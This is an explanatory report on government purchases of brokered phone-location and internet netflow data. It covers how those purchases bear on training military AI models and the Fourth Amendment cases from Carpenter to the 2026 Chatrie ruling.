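# Government Acquisition of Public and Brokered Data for Training Military AI

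## Background: the agencies, the data and what training a model means

Military and intelligence agencies in the United States and Europe buy personal data from companies that trade in it and copy more from the open web. Analysts use the data to look people up, and engineers can also use it to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn patterns from many examples and apply them to new cases.

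The central legal question is whether an agency that would need a warrant to demand someone's records may buy the same kind of records and train a model on them. It became pressing in the United States after 2018, when the Supreme Court decided in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a long run of a person's location records from a phone company. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, later asked a panel of outside advisers to examine the agencies' use of commercial data. The panel pointed out that the same type of location history was openly for sale for millions of Americans (ODNI 2022). The agencies' own rules treat data as public if anyone can buy it, so an agency can buy it without a warrant. The panel did not try to decide whether the Constitution allows this. Its terms of reference excluded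 independent legal analysis, and it worked from the agencies' own reading of the law.

The agencies defend buying the data on the grounds that it is openly for sale. Foreign intelligence services can buy the same files, and the US agencies told the panel that they would be at a significant disadvantage without them. The panel agreed that the data had intelligence value, but it also concluded that sellers now offer information about nearly everyone that a government could once have obtained, if at all, only by investigating a particular person for a reason. Training a model on the data complicates both positions. An engineer can train a model on ten million location histories without looking at any of them, which makes the intrusion seem smaller. But the finished model may let an analyst draw conclusions about people whom the agency had no grounds to investigate.

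### Who buys and who sells

The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, runs the US armed forces and several intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works with satellite images and maps. All three belong to the US intelligence community, a group of eighteen agencies that also includes the CIA and parts of civilian departments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) writes common rules for the group. Those rules do not bind the rest of the Defense Department, which the panel noted may also use commercial data for its own missions.

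The sellers are data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many places and sell it. The panel's examples included Acxiom, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters; LexisNexis was advertising more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources. Brokers seldom deal with the people whose data they sell. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found in 2014 that brokers combine a few details from each source, such as a voter roll, a warranty card or a browsing history, into a more complete profile, and that most consumers don't know about this. Phone location data comes largely from apps and from the automated auctions for online advertising space.

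European services buy as well. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by a Berlin think tank, lists Dutch, Norwegian and Hungarian cases.

### Bought data and public data

Two official terms cover most of this material. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) defines *commercially available information* as data of a kind that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to other non-government customers. A broker's file of phone locations is an example. The definition also includes data that a company supplies for the government's exclusive use, but excludes anything an agency obtains by legal process, such as a warrant or a subpoena. A person's location history therefore counts if an agency buys it, but not if a court orders a company to hand it over. A signed policy has since replaced the 2024 document,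 according to the online guide *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. The core of the definition also appears on ODNI's public web page *Commercially Available Information*.

*Publicly available information* is anything that someone has published or broadcast, that the public can reach online (such as an open post on a social network), or that a casual observer could see or hear. The official definition also includes anything the public can get by subscription or purchase, so it covers a broker's location file as well as a newspaper.

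For a long time that did little harm, because most of what the public could buy was newspapers, directories and property records. The panel concluded that the category "is no longer a good proxy for non-sensitive information", and location records are one reason. Each row usually carries an advertising ID, a resettable code that identifies a phone to advertisers and links that phone's rows together. Read in order, the rows reveal a pattern of life, meaning someone's routines, contacts and movements, even if the file contains no names. The panel cited *New York Times* journalists who obtained 50 billion location points from more than 12 million phones and, with some public information, began putting names to them within minutes. They followed President Trump's movements through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail.

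American intelligence rules give special protection to *US persons*, meaning citizens, permanent residents, and certain US groups and companies. This protection comes mainly from Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981. Under the order, each agency follows its own guidelines, which the Attorney General approves. Other people whose data appears in the same broker's file get much less protection.

### Searching, retrieval and training

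A broker's file might have four columns: an advertising ID, a latitude, a longitude and a time. It might show that the phone with the ID 7F3A is at a house overnight, arrives at an army base at eight on most weekday mornings, and stops at a clinic on Thursdays.

An analyst can search the file by typing in 7F3A, which brings up that phone's rows, or by drawing a box round the clinic, which brings up every phone that stopped there. Both searches return records as the broker supplied them. A well-kept system also logs who searched, for what, and on whose approval. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that defence intelligence rules require a written justification for some searches of data about US persons. Overseers can count the log entries, and in January 2021 DIA was able to tell Congress that it had allowed five searches of its US phone-location database in two and a half years.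 When the time limit for keeping a record runs out, someone can delete the row.

The agency can also connect the file to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When an analyst asks in plain English where 7F3A stays overnight, software finds the matching rows and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval, and US intelligence lawyers call it a form of "augmentation". The file stays in its own database, and the model does not change. Deleting 7F3A from the database keeps it out of later answers, but saved answers and any reports that quote them remain.

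Training changes the model itself. A model contains a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into a prediction. To train one on the location file, engineers might feed in the first part of a phone's day and have the model predict the next stop. Suppose that for 7F3A, leaving the house at 7.40, the model gives the army base a probability of 0.20, and the base was in fact the next stop. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An algorithm then works out how the error E would respond to a small change in each weight w, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

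w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. On the next pass the model might give the base 0.21, for an error of 1.56. One such step achieves almost nothing. Millions of them, over millions of phones, leave weights that capture regularities: which neighbourhoods send people to which workplaces, what hours soldiers keep, how a delivery driver's day differs from a courier's.

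Engineers can start with an existing model. A foundation model is a large model that its developer has trained on very broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a narrower set of data, and it works by the same small adjustments.

Once training ends, the model has no row for 7F3A to look up or delete, although large models sometimes memorise unusual or often-repeated passages closely enough to reproduce them. If the agency later finds that it should never have held 7F3A's records, it can erase them from the database in seconds, but Feldman reports that the only reliable way to remove their influence from the weights is to train the model again without them.

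This also changes what an inspector can find. An inspector can tell from a search log that an analyst looked at a particular phone. A trained model's weights are numbers with no index by person, so proof that 7F3A was in the training set has to come from outside the model, from the contract with the broker, the preserved training file or the engineers' notes. If an agency doesn't keep these records, its overseers have very little to examine. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to the whole intelligence community, calls for minimum standards for documenting training data and for a central registry of models.

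### Acquiring, training and using

Separate legal questions arise when an agency acquires data, when someone trains a model on it, and when an analyst uses the trained model, so resolving the questions at one stage does not resolve those at the next.

Acquiring data raises questions under the Fourth Amendment (the Constitution's limit on searches), privacy statutes and the intelligence rules on *collection*. ODNI defines collection as an agency's receipt of information for official purposes, whether or not the agency keeps it. It distinguishes this from *access*, which means viewing information, or buying a licence to view it, while the information stays outside the agency's control. An agency that pays for a login to a broker's website may thus have access to billions of records without having collected any. The 2024 framework applies to both, which closes part of the gap, but the distinction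 still determines when each duty begins.

The 2025 directive allows intelligence agencies to train models only on synthetic (artificially generated) data or on data they have obtained and used lawfully. The same limit applies to contractors who train models for them. A lawful purchase is not enough, because the use must also be lawful. For instance, a broker's licence might permit searches but forbid training, or an agency's guidelines might allow it to hold a record for a purpose that training does not serve.

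Using a model raises questions even for an agency that has bought no data and trained nothing. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), written by government lawyers, addresses these questions for foundation models. An analyst needs an authorised purpose for every prompt. If the model returns information that the agency does not already hold, and the analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected that information. Acquiring a ready-made model, however, does not generally count as collecting the data used to train it. This distinction matters in practice because the Defense Department relies on commercial models, whose developers choose the data and train the models before the department acquires them. On 31 August 2026, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on the department's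 AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The public record is strongest on acquisition. Federal contract notices name brokers and products, and in September 2026 ODNI published its first public report on the intelligence community's commercial data, with figures on purchases of sensitive data and some of the spending. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) criticizes federal law enforcement agencies for not yet matching it. The record of acquisition is still incomplete. The panel wrote in 2022 that earlier attempts to reconstruct purchases from procurement files had not succeeded, and its first recommendation was that the agencies catalogue what they buy.

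There is much less evidence about training. The same panel wrote two sentences on it, saying that commercial data "may be useful" for building AI models and that such models could then produce analysis, but gave no example. British evidence goes further. Interface quotes an official review of the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance statute, in which the reviewer said that the intelligence services were already training models and were likely to do more of it, using data that was mostly public and "sometimes commercially curated". The reviewer defended the practice on the grounds that the services study the structure of the whole dataset and do not look for individuals in it. That is a fair description of a training run, but it does not cover what happens afterwards, when an analyst can apply the model to one person's records.

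Feldman names Defense Llama, a U.S. system that engineers have certainly fine-tuned for national security work. Scale AI built it from Meta's Llama model, and it runs on classified government networks. The fine-tuning material Feldman lists consists of military doctrine, international humanitarian law and intelligence community guides, and includes no brokered personal data.

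## How personal data reaches military and intelligence agencies

A record showing that a phone was at a clinic on a particular Thursday starts with an app on that phone. The data can leave the phone through two main channels.

One channel is the software development kit (SDK), a package of code from another company that developers add to their apps for jobs such as maps or advertising. A location broker's SDK reads the phone's position and sends it to the broker. Joseph Cox (2020) traced this channel for the news site Motherboard in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*. His main example was X-Mode, a broker whose SDK was in about 400 apps. X-Mode paid developers by audience size, so an app with 50,000 daily users in the United States earned $1,500 a month, or three cents a user. X-Mode's chief executive said the company reached 25 million devices a month in the United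 States and 40 million elsewhere. Cox installed some of the apps on test phones and monitored what they transmitted. Muslim Pro, which reminds users when to pray, sent X-Mode the phone's location, the name of its wifi network, the time and the phone's model.

The other channel is the advertising auction, which needs no broker's code in the app. When an app has space for an advertisement, software offers it for sale in an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. The offer, or bid request, describes the phone so that advertisers can decide what to pay, and it often includes the advertising ID and a location. The exchange that runs the auction sends the request to many bidders at once. Losing bidders receive this data too, so a company can take part mainly to harvest it. Interface notes that registering as a buyer is fairly easy. US Customs and Border Protection acknowledged in an internal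 analysis, reported by the news site 404 Media in 2026, that the location data it acquired for a pilot between 2019 and 2021 came from both kits and auctions.

Any single app sees 7F3A only now and then. An aggregator, which may also be the broker, collects rows from many apps and sorts them by advertising ID. For 7F3A, the joined rows for one Thursday might look like this:

| Advertising ID | Time | Place | Origin of the row |
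|---|---|---|---|
| 7F3A | 02.10 | House | Kit in a weather app |
| 7F3A | 07.58 | Army base | Auction for an advertisement in a game |
| 7F3A | 12.20 | Clinic | Kit in a step counter |
| 7F3A | 23.30 | House | Kit in a weather app |

Neither the weather app nor the game held this sequence. According to the advocacy group EPIC, Locate X, a search tool that several US agencies have bought, uses the advertising ID in this way to build a device history that can cover months or years.

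The broker then sells the history, often to another company that resells it. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) described a chain that runs from app developers to brokers, then to defence contractors, and then to the government. People at one end of the chain often know little about the other. Nicolas Dedouche, whose company made a screen-sharing app with more than a million downloads, told Cox that he hadn't known X-Mode sold to military contractors. Muslim Pro's privacy policy did not mention X-Mode. X-Mode answered that its contracts required apps to obtain consent and that it audited the apps, but it had no technical barrier to block data from phones whose owners had not agreed.

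The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the data broker X-Mode in January 2024. Senator Ron Wyden interpreted the case to mean that companies must tell people their data may go to government contractors for national security purposes, and must get their consent. He knew of no company that gave such a warning. An agency that buys data at the end of a chain of sellers has little chance of checking what a particular device's owner agreed to.

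### Why removing names does little

Sellers can call this data anonymous because the rows contain no names. But if a phone is at the same address every night, its owner probably lives there. Anyone can look up the owner of a house in a property register, or buy the names of its residents from another broker. If four people live in the house, the phone's weekday trips to the army base identify its owner as the one who works there, and its visits to the clinic can then be linked to that person's name.

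Resetting the advertising ID gives less protection than the owner might hope. If the old ID disappears on a Monday and a new one appears in the same house that night and at the same base the next morning, an aggregator can link the two histories.

A former employee of Babel Street, which sells Locate X, told Cox that staff "could absolutely deanonymize a person" and sometimes played with the tool. The Intercept reported that Anomaly Six, a start-up that buys location data from apps, followed CIA and NSA employees on their commutes in a demonstration. It did this without a personnel list, because a phone that goes to an intelligence agency's headquarters every morning reveals where its owner works, and the other end of the commute is the owner's home. German journalists found the same exposure in Europe, reporting how easily a buyer could obtain 3.6 billion location points, some from the phones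 of soldiers and intelligence staff.

Making location data less precise protects people more than deleting their names. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) includes a scoring sheet that grades location data about Americans by precision. Locations accurate only to more than 1,000 metres count as moderately sensitive, more precise ones as highly sensitive, and precise ones that follow a person over time as extremely sensitive. Reducing accuracy to a kilometre hides a house in a suburb but not an isolated farmhouse. It also makes the data less useful for finding a person, which is often why an agency wants it.

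### Ways of getting the data

The simplest method is for an agency to buy the dataset. The agency, or another acting for it, stores the data on government systems. It can then filter the data, combine it with its own files and set its own rules for searching it. It also pays for storage, and may buy data that another agency already has.

Many agencies subscribe to a search platform instead. A user of Babel Street's Locate X draws a shape on a map, sees every device inside it that the company has data on, and can follow one of them to the other places it has been. Babel Street's terms set no limit on the number of searches. Webloc, from the Israeli-American company Penlink, offers similar searches of advertising data. It is an add-on to Tangles, Penlink's tool for analysing social media and the dark web.

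Contract records can leave it unclear which product an agency uses. AI Analytics' *SpyLedger procurement and oversight* (2026) includes a $2,284,750 purchase order that Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed with Penlink in September 2025. The order lists Tangles and another product, Cobweb, but not Webloc, so it does not prove that the agency bought location data. In a clearer case, members of Congress announced in June 2026 that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had decided to end a Webloc contract.

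When an agency uses a vendor's platform, or connects its own software to the vendor's database, the data can stay on the vendor's servers. This saves the agency storage but gives the vendor a record of what the agency is looking for. If an analyst searches for phones near a particular building in a foreign capital, the search itself is secret. The Space Force therefore tells its units to seek contracts that forbid vendors from sharing or selling queries, or using them for anything except auditing. It also tells them to consider whether queries from several intelligence agencies to the same vendor might form a pattern that reveals an operation. The arrangement also makes inspection harder, because a private company owns the database and perhaps the only full log of searches. Interface wants governments to require an inventory of the databases agencies can reach remotely as well as those they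 hold.

Interface suggests that intelligence services may also bypass brokers by using shell companies to register as advertising buyers and collecting location data directly from the auctions. It gives no documented case of this.

How an agency obtains data affects what it can do with AI. Engineers need individual records in bulk to train a model on location histories, and a purchased dataset supplies them. A subscription to Locate X ordinarily lets an analyst run queries and view the results. Engineers could in principle assemble a training file from thousands of queries, but the vendor's licence might forbid it. A subscription is therefore weaker evidence than a bulk delivery that an agency could have trained a model on the data.

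### What US agencies have bought

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the clearest example of an agency receiving personal data in bulk. In a memo to Wyden's office dated 15 January 2021, DIA said it funded "another agency" that bought smartphone location data. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reported that the data was not separated by country when it arrived. DIA moved the location points inside the United States to a separate database, which analysts could search only with permission from the agency's leadership, lawyers and oversight office. It did not seek warrants, because it believed that *Carpenter* does not require them for purchased data.

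The five searches that DIA reported to Congress were, strictly, five grants of permission, and the memo does not give the number of searches analysts ran under each. Wilkins (2021) quotes DIA as saying that the two and a half years began when it first bought this data, which puts the start at about mid-2018, around the time of the *Carpenter* ruling. The count covers only the American database. DIA sorted points by where the phone was, so the movements of an American travelling in Germany would presumably have stayed with the foreign data, which analysts could search without those approvals. The memo does not identify the agency that bought the data, the vendor or the price.

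Cox's investigation found two separate streams of data that are easy to confuse. In April 2020 Special Operations Command, which directs the military's special forces, bought additional licences for Locate X and for Babel X, a text analysis tool, in a bundle that cost about $90,600. A spokesman confirmed the purchase and said that the command used the software to support missions overseas. In the other stream, X-Mode took data from Muslim Pro and other apps and sold it to military contractors. Two defence companies, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Systems & Technology Research, appeared on an archived list of X-Mode's partners. In September 2020 X-Mode's lawyers told Wyden's staff that data from phones in the United States was reaching military customers through contractors, but refused to identify those customers.

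Later accounts have merged the Locate X and X-Mode data streams. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, 2026), for example, says that Special Operations Command bought the prayer app's data. Cox's evidence does not establish this, because he did not determine which apps supplied Locate X or which military units received X-Mode's data. He also knew of no operation that had used either. The figure of 98 million that usually accompanies the story is the number of times people had downloaded Muslim Pro worldwide, not the number of people the military could track. X-Mode claimed to track about 65 million devices a month across all its apps. After Cox's article appeared, Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

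The National Security Agency buys a different kind of record, called netflow. A netflow record shows which two internet addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the contents. In a letter dated 11 December 2023, the agency's director, General Paul Nakasone, told Wyden that NSA buys netflow on communications entirely within the United States as well as on those with one end abroad. He gave protecting defence companies' networks as an example of how it is used. He also wrote that NSA does not buy location data from phones "known to be used in the United States", or from cars known to be there.

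Senator Ron Wyden published the letter on 25 January 2024. The Defense Department had given his office the information in March 2021 but refused to let him release it until he blocked the confirmation of the NSA's next director. His office's announcement, *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans’ Internet Browsing Records* (2024), goes somewhat further than the letter by calling the data browsing records. Netflow can show that a home connection reached a suicide hotline's server, which is sensitive, but it does not list the pages that someone read. Where many websites share one address, it may not even reveal which site the person visited.

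According to Just Security, several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes browsing histories and the contents of communications.

Along with NSA's letter, Wyden published two letters about the rest of the Defense Department from Ronald Moultrie, then the under secretary responsible for intelligence. Moultrie confirmed that defence components, including intelligence components, buy commercial data that includes the locations of phones in the United States, as well as netflow on domestic communications. He added that components must report any acquisition of location data from cars, and that none had done so. When Wyden asked which components besides DIA bought phone locations, Moultrie gave a list, but only NSA's name is visible in the published copy. Moultrie then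 repeated NSA's denial about phones known to be in the United States. He also wrote that the department's inspector general had not reviewed the purchases.

Moultrie said the data supports intelligence, cybersecurity and personnel security missions. Personnel security is the least controversial, since people who apply for a security clearance sign a form consenting to background checks. Neither he nor Nakasone mentioned training AI models.

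These disclosures are all at least two years old, and officials have been less forthcoming since. At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Wyden asked DIA's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, whether the agency still bought Americans' location data without a warrant. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* reports that Adams did not answer yes or no, but said that all of DIA's purchases of commercial data followed the law.

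Wyden also asked Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the bureau used "all tools" and that "we do purchase commercially available information", which he said had produced valuable intelligence. Wyden took this as an admission. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) reports that the bureau later told a reporter Patel had not said it was buying Americans' location data. His words fit either interpretation, because commercially available information also includes address histories and company records. His answer still differed from that of his predecessor, Christopher Wray, who testified in 2023 that the FBI had once bought location data from internet advertising for a national security pilot and no longer did so.

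The Space Force's memorandum of 7 May 2026 is better evidence that military purchases continue. It orders intelligence units to record all their commercial data acquisitions and licences in a catalogue shared across the intelligence community, and gives them a year to assess the sensitivity of data they had already bought. One category in its scoring system covers datasets made up mainly of information about Americans. The published text does not show whether the service owns any such dataset.

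### The planned portal

In its *Solutions Solicitation*, a call for proposals posted on 8 April 2025, ODNI complained that vendors were selling the same or similar data to many agencies, each of which stored its own copy. It said attempts to fix this had led to "exorbitantly priced" contracts for platforms that analysts rarely used. Vendors also repackaged one another's data, so the agencies struggled to tell what each vendor added.

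ODNI's remedy was an Intelligence Community Data Consortium. A private company, the consortium manager, would take requests from the agencies, find the data, negotiate with the vendors and handle the contracts. Analysts would reach the results through a single website, icdata.gov, on unclassified systems. The solicitation listed three kinds of access: queries sent by software to a vendor's database, logins to vendors' platforms, and bulk data. The preferred design was "zero copy", in which data stays on the vendor's equipment as far as possible. ODNI planned to use a prototype agreement, which is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules and could lead to further work for the same company without competition.

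According to more detailed contract documents obtained by The Intercept, users would eventually be able to analyse the data with large language models and run sentiment analysis, which tries to infer people's opinions from what they write or do. The portal would carry data in ODNI's sensitive category, and vendors would help decide whether their own products belonged in that category. Some agencies outside intelligence and defence would have access. Usernames would not show which agency an analyst worked for. This might keep vendors from learning about an operation, but it would also make it harder for anyone examining a vendor's records to tell who had searched for what. An ODNI spokesperson told The Intercept that the project would reduce duplicate contracts and uphold Americans' rights, but did not answer when asked how the portal would use AI.

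These plans would apply models to purchased data, and The Intercept did not report any plan to train a model on it. A language model that summarises search results from a vendor's database only retrieves data. Zero copy would make training harder, since engineers cannot easily train on rows that never leave the vendor. The bulk option would remove that obstacle, and a single buyer with pooled money and standard terms could negotiate training rights for all eighteen agencies at once.

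It is unclear whether the portal exists. The idea dates from the Biden administration, when officials called it the Data Co-Op. The trade site Intelligence Community News recorded a notice about it in August 2024 and the formal solicitation in April 2025. ODNI does not appear to have announced a winning bidder or a launch since then. *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), ODNI's March summary of its technology projects, does not mention the portal either. That omission is weak evidence that the project ended, since the summary is mostly about cybersecurity and computer networks. ODNI could have dropped the project, delayed it or continued it without publicity.

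## Whether buying personal data is a search under the Fourth Amendment

DIA and the other agencies bought Americans' phone records without warrants. Whether the Constitution allowed them to depends on what counts as a search. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It does not apply when an official gets information without searching or seizing anything, so no judge has to approve. A search must be reasonable, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant first. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must describe the search specifically.

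Whether buying location records is a search matters so much for training because the Fourth Amendment requires warrants to be particular. An officer might persuade a judge that one phone's location history would help solve a burglary, but it is hard to imagine a judge approving a warrant for ten million phones because engineers wanted varied data. If buying the records is a search that needs a warrant, agencies could still get them one suspect at a time, but they probably couldn't buy them in bulk.

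### From bank records to cell towers

To decide whether a search had occurred, courts once asked mainly whether officials had trespassed on someone's property. The Supreme Court went beyond that question in *Katz v. United States* (1967), holding that government agents conducted a search when they recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. Under the current test, which comes from Justice Harlan's concurrence, officials conduct a search if they intrude on something a person tries to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

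In the 1970s the Court limited the test. It found no search when the government obtained a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), or the phone numbers a man had dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that the men had given the information to a company and so had taken the risk that the company would pass it to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) traces it to cases in which suspects confided in undercover agents, where it is easier to say that someone took a risk by talking.

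If the third-party doctrine applied in full to smartphones, agencies would have less need to buy location data, since they could demand it from phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine that far in *Carpenter*. Police investigating a string of robberies had made wireless carriers hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The justices held, five to four, that getting seven days of these records was a search. The majority reasoned that a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices with its owner, and that police can look back through its movements without having picked a suspect in advance. It also found that owners do not really volunteer the records, because the phone creates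 them whenever it is on.

Chief Justice Roberts called the *Carpenter* decision narrow. He left *Miller* and *Smith* standing and did not say whether the police could obtain fewer than seven days of records without a warrant. He also did not address "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security" (quoted in Solove, *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, 2026). Military agencies can therefore argue that *Carpenter* never covered their work, whether they buy data or demand it.

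### *Chatrie v. United States*

Eight years later, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a much shorter location record. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 while apparently on the phone, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to report the phones within 150 metres of the credit union. Google could do this because its optional Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

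The warrant had three steps. Google first gave the police an hour of location data for 19 phones, without names. The officers picked nine of these and got two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle, again without names. They then picked three and got the owners' names. A grand jury charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery.

On 29 June 2026, six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for herself, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

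Kagan treated Location History as a more intrusive version of the records in Carpenter. It logged a phone's location about 720 times a day and could show which floor of a building the phone was on, and users consulted it as a kind of journal of where they had been. The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. She answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum amount of intrusion. Two hours is also a weak limit when the police can choose, with hindsight, which two hours to take from a complete record.

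The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie must have chosen to share his movements because only about a third of Google's account holders had switched Location History on. Kagan replied that Google prompted people repeatedly to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. That prompt did not tell them how often or how precisely Google would record their location. She added that almost everything a person does on a smartphone involves some kind of opt-in, and that someone who does ordinary things with a phone is not sharing private information that "then can be freely passed on to the government".

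Gorsuch would abandon the *Katz* test and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. He thought it did, as one of the "effects" the amendment names. Google described it in its terms as the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. He compared leaving it on Google's servers to handing car keys to a valet. In his view, the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google go through the data, and again when officers examined the results.

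Alito thought that *Miller* settled the case. Google, like the bank, used the records for its business, including advertising, and had told its users that it might share them with the police. He argued that even by *Carpenter*'s standards, two hours of location data around a credit union revealed little, and that people could leave Location History off. He also asked where the Court would draw the line, since card payments can reveal as much as a phone's movements and *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*, wrote one paragraph saying that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements. Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case, partly because the technique is obsolete. In July 2025 Google moved Location History to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change does not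 affect the files that brokers compile from other apps and advertising auctions.

The Court left the lawfulness of the search to the Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, which must decide whether the warrant met the requirements of probable cause and particularity at each step. It must also reconsider whether the evidence is admissible regardless under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant. Jackson and Sotomayor would have found the second and third steps unlawful because the officers chose which phones to follow.

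### The argument that a purchase is different

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police compelled a company to hand over records. Agencies that buy data say their purchases are different because the seller is willing. In letters the Department of Defense (2023) sent to Senator Wyden, Under Secretary Moultrie wrote that he knew of no law or court decision requiring a court order for information that foreign adversaries, companies and private people can also buy. General Nakasone wrote that NSA's purchases would continue to comply with "federal judicial precedent". DIA had already told Wyden its position on *Carpenter* (Common Dreams, 2021), which Tokson notes covers both buying and using commercial data. All of these statements predate *Chatrie*.

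In the R Street Institute's *Office of Homeland Security Circumventing Warrant Requirement by Buying Cellphone Location Data*, Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, sums up the argument that buying data is not a search: "the government is a commercial purchaser like anybody else." The argument has some precedent in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), where the Supreme Court held that police who walked into a shop and bought pornographic magazines had neither searched the shop nor seized anything. But nobody in that case claimed a right to privacy in the contents of the magazines.

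Orin Kerr, a law professor, defends the purchase of personal data, at least under present conditions, by comparing a phone user and a company to two people who share a house. If one housemate lets the police in while the other is out, the search is lawful, even if the absent one would have refused. On this view, a company that holds a user's records also has authority over them, so it may consent to the government obtaining them, whether or not the government pays. The comparison does not depend on the third-party doctrine, because the search of the house is lawful even though the absent housemate has a reasonable expectation of privacy there.

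Government lawyers have also made two narrower arguments. The first is that people give apps permission to record their location, which IRS officials took to mean that *Carpenter* did not protect the data. The second is that the data is labelled with advertising IDs and contains no names, so an agency buying it learns about devices, not people.

### The case against purchases

Tokson's main reply is that the government is a very unusual customer. Venntel markets its location tracking to the public sector and sells it to federal agencies, and a licence costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Babel Street says it does not sell Locate X to commercial clients. Fog Reveal, a cheaper service popular with local police, costs at least $7,500 a year and admits only authorised users. Marketers can buy location data, but it comes in large blocks without names and is not designed for following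 individuals.

This argument is persuasive for the search platforms but weaker for the bulk files engineers would need for training, because an agency may be buying much the same product as an advertiser. Tokson himself describes a Catholic group that spent millions of dollars on data from gay dating apps and used it to expose priests. ODNI's panel reported that foreign governments can also buy the data.

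Tokson's second argument applies even if anyone can buy the data. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a thermal camera at a house and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Anyone could buy or rent such a camera, but the Court still found a search because members of the public did not generally use them. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), it found a search when an agent squeezed a bus passenger's bag, although another passenger might have touched it. Tokson concludes that a few determined buyers do not make location histories public. He then imagines Venntel selling heat scans of houses, so that an agent could type in an address and pay for the image. He thinks courts would surely call that a search, and he sees no reason to treat paying for phone records differently.

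Courts also refuse to let governments get round constitutional limits by indirect means, and Tokson finds the timing of some purchases suspicious. Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought Venntel licences on 7 August 2018, about six weeks after *Carpenter*. But the IRS used Venntel briefly from 2017 to early 2018, before the ruling, so a wish to avoid *Carpenter* cannot explain every purchase. Rahbar (2022) also argues in *Laundering Data* that the purchases violate *Carpenter* and evade the Fourth Amendment, but accepts that the amendment does not regulate open-market transactions in general.

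Tokson disagrees with Kerr and compares an app company to a landlord rather than a housemate. Housemates can consent to a police search for each other because they both use the same rooms, but the Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot let the police search a flat while a tenant lives there. Like a landlord, an app company owns the records, but they don't concern its own private life, and it seldom looks at any one person's. The comparison fits a company that only stores data better than it fits a broker, whose business is to use and sell the data.

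The critics also face the problem that the Fourth Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Aaron Sobel's *End-Running Warrants* addresses this problem. A weather app that logs its users is not conducting a search in the constitutional sense. To find a search, a court must either treat the broker as the government's agent or hold that the agency itself conducts one when it receives the data. The first route may work against a company that gathers data only for the police. But X-Mode also collected locations for commercial customers, so it would be hard to treat it as the army's agent every time it collected a phone's location.

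### Purchases after *Chatrie*

Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* most weakens the argument from app permissions. She rejected an approach that would protect some apps and features but not others, and her examples of apps that use location included weather, maps, fitness and fast food apps, the same kinds that supply data to brokers. A court that follows her reasoning will have difficulty finding that 7F3A's owner gave up Fourth Amendment protection by using a weather app.

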